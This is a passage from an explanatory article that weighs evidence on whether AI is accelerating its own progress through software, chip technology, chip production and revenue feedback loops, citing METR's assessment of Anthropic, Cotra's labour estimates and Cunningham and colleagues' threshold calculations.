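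Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell shares to the public, so evidence of rapid progress could be valuable to it. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

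The index may overstate progress because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Salvaggio stresses that companies now train models specifically on such tasks by rewarding answers that a program can verify. Better scores therefore needn't mean better judgement about which research to pursue. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

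An acceleration confined to such tasks could still matter for the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so if optimising code and training methods were enough to keep AI improving, the loop could accelerate even while AI remained mediocre at messier work. Salvaggio's objection is strongest if AI research also depends on skills that nobody can score automatically.

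METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models.

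### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have more than doubled the researchers' own speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate software from chips, since effective compute grows through both. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software has to supply all the extra growth. At the earlier growth rates of 4.2 times a year for computing power and 3 times for algorithms, software would have to progress 3.3 times as fast to double the total pace. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times. She uses 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

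Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important, research output rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the pace keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of ten.

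The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour and experiments equal weight. With equal weights, labour has to rise 6.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If labour has three quarters of the weight, it has to rise only 3.4-fold. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

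The agreement adds little support. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity differs from the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic has defined a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". AI progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. But a doubled pace could be a one-off gain, so crossing the threshold doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

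### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the software loop can sustain acceleration alone. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI capability improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with more capable AI. As before, the product must be above 1 for the loop to sustain acceleration.

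They use their estimate of 1 for the return to research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the link to capability. The index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. One more point therefore takes an improvement in algorithms of about 15% (1 divided by 6.5), which takes about 15% more research effort. If the extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, that gain is enough to produce the next point.

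Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points.

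The true average may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it describes only people's work, while research also needs experiments. Cotra's tenfold labour gain also suggests a lower average. If labour and experiments are equally important, it raises research output about 3.2-fold, which is at most about 7% per point when spread over at least 16 points.

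But an average over almost the whole history of AI coding agents is weak evidence about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the staff polls were accurate, moving from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model doubled productivity. That would be a gain of more than 15% per point if the new model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

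The threshold is uncertain too. The estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier imply a return to research between 0.83 and 2.1. At the lower end, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 19%. At the upper end it would only have to raise it by 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

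A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster, so the 9% estimate is compatible with METR's finding. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, the loop's strength is 0.6. Each improvement that comes from people or new chips leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement, then 0.36, then 0.22 and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. Software progress could eventually become 2.5 times as fast and then settle at that pace. To tell this apart from the start of an explosion, one would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after growth in staff and computing power slows.

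### Does the loop need to be five to ten times stronger?

Naam argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

Much of the gap probably comes from differing estimates of how much AI already helps with research. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 3% a point. Over 16 points, that would make research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The lower figures could be right, since technical workers in a METR survey early in 2026 put their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and such estimates may be too high.

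METR's assessment, published after Naam's essay, makes the pessimistic end of his range harder to defend. If software progress at Anthropic is 2 to 3 times as fast as before, and AI is the main reason, research productivity must have risen by more than 1.3 times. A supporter of Naam could reply that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that the index favours tasks that are easy for AI. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, is undecided. He notes that Naam's case depends on many assumptions, and thinks AI will become strongly superhuman in most respects whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

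The evidence on the two sides is less independent than it looks. Kwa, Cotra and two of the paper's authors work at METR, and all of them draw on Anthropic's data. Similar measurements from inside OpenAI or Google would be more useful than another analysis of the same figures.

### AI in chip design

AI has helped with parts of chip design for years. Google has used AlphaChip, a system trained by reinforcement learning, to help lay out its TPU chips since 2020. It places large blocks of circuitry, such as memory, so that the wires between them stay short. Engineers still decide what the chip should compute, write its logic and check that it works. Some researchers have disputed how much AlphaChip improves on conventional layout software.

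AlphaChip is also an odd example of feedback, because it is a specialised system that does not automatically improve when language models do. Better TPUs help Google train a better Gemini, its main family of language models, but AlphaChip does not benefit unless engineers find a way to use Gemini to improve it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer to a real loop because Gemini models write the program changes that it tests. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google planned to include the simplified circuit in a future TPU. It also made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

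AlphaEvolve is an example of AI contributing to two loops at once, since the kernel is part of the software loop and the circuit is part of the chip technology loop. Its effect on the overall pace is small, and neither system contributes to the manufacturing research at TSMC and ASML.

The chip technology loop could make a difference without becoming very strong. By the earlier calculation, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 could sustain acceleration if AI did 8% of hardware research and the return to that research were 5. On Naam's figures, the software loop has a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would have to do 16 to 18%. If the return were 3, AI would have to do 13% in the first case and 27 to 30% in the second. Only work that increases with the supply of AI labour counts towards these shares, which excludes most conventional design software and probably AlphaChip. The examples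 from Google seem to fall well short of even 8% of hardware research worldwide, though nobody has measured the share.

### Who builds the chips, and who pays for them?

On the strict definition, the chip production loop has barely started. The supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but very little of this growth comes from AI doing the building. Modern fabs already run with few people on the factory floor, because machines process the wafers and overhead vehicles carry them between machines, but this is conventional automation that chipmakers introduced long before today's AI. People still build the fabs, install and repair the equipment, and run most of the supply chain. A shortage of workers delayed TSMC's American plans, which shows how far robots are from replacing them.

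AI can still increase the supply of chips by earning the money that pays for them. This economic loop works even while people do all the building, because they would build less if AI earned less.

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it accounts for most of the revenue.

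Cunningham and colleagues' formula could be used to estimate the strength of this economic loop, though they have not yet done so. An extra point on the index takes about 15% more computing power if the algorithms stay the same. If that point raises a company's budget by at least 15%, and chip prices don't rise, the company can afford the computing power for the next point. The threshold is the same as for research productivity.

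Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, revenue that triples each year grows by about 7% per point, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 0.5. Revenue growth of 4.7 times a year works out to 10% per point, and eightfold growth to 14%, just below the threshold. Anthropic's tenfold growth would reach the threshold, but part of that growth may come at the expense of competitors.

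A software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 sum to 1.1, so together they could sustain acceleration, although neither could alone. The total would be higher if it included the experiments that revenue also pays for. If Naam is right about software, the sum is only 0.6 to 0.7 at the same rate of revenue growth, and progress would not keep accelerating.

The calculation probably overstates the strength of the economic loop. It attributes every new sale to better AI, including sales to customers who are only now adopting what older models could already do. It also ignores delays, since revenue earned this year may pay for chips that aren't running until next year or later. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower.

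Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so it depends more on expected revenue than on actual revenue. This shortens the delay, because a company can order chips before it has earned the money for them. It also makes the loop fragile, because orders could fall if investors lost confidence, even while AI kept improving.

Physical and political limits, such as TSMC's packaging shortage, can also prevent revenue from buying more computing power, in which case it mostly raises the price of working chips. Data centres need sites and electricity, and local opposition is growing. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have abandoned projects worth $85 billion over three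 years.

| Loop | What AI does now | Evidence of feedback | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code and leads about a quarter of its AI research | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI; Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% a point, against the 15% needed | Setting priorities, supervising the work and recognising failed approaches |
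| Chip technology | Helps lay out Google's chips and improves some circuits | Gemini has helped to improve the chips that train it, but the known gains are small | Most chip design and checking, and nearly all manufacturing research |
| Chip production, strictly defined | Very little, since the automation in fabs is mostly conventional | Almost none so far | Building fabs, installing and repairing equipment, and most of the supply chain |
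| Economic feedback through revenue | Earns money that helps to pay for chips | Frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, though investors still fund most spending | Buying AI services, investing in AI companies, and building fabs and data centres |
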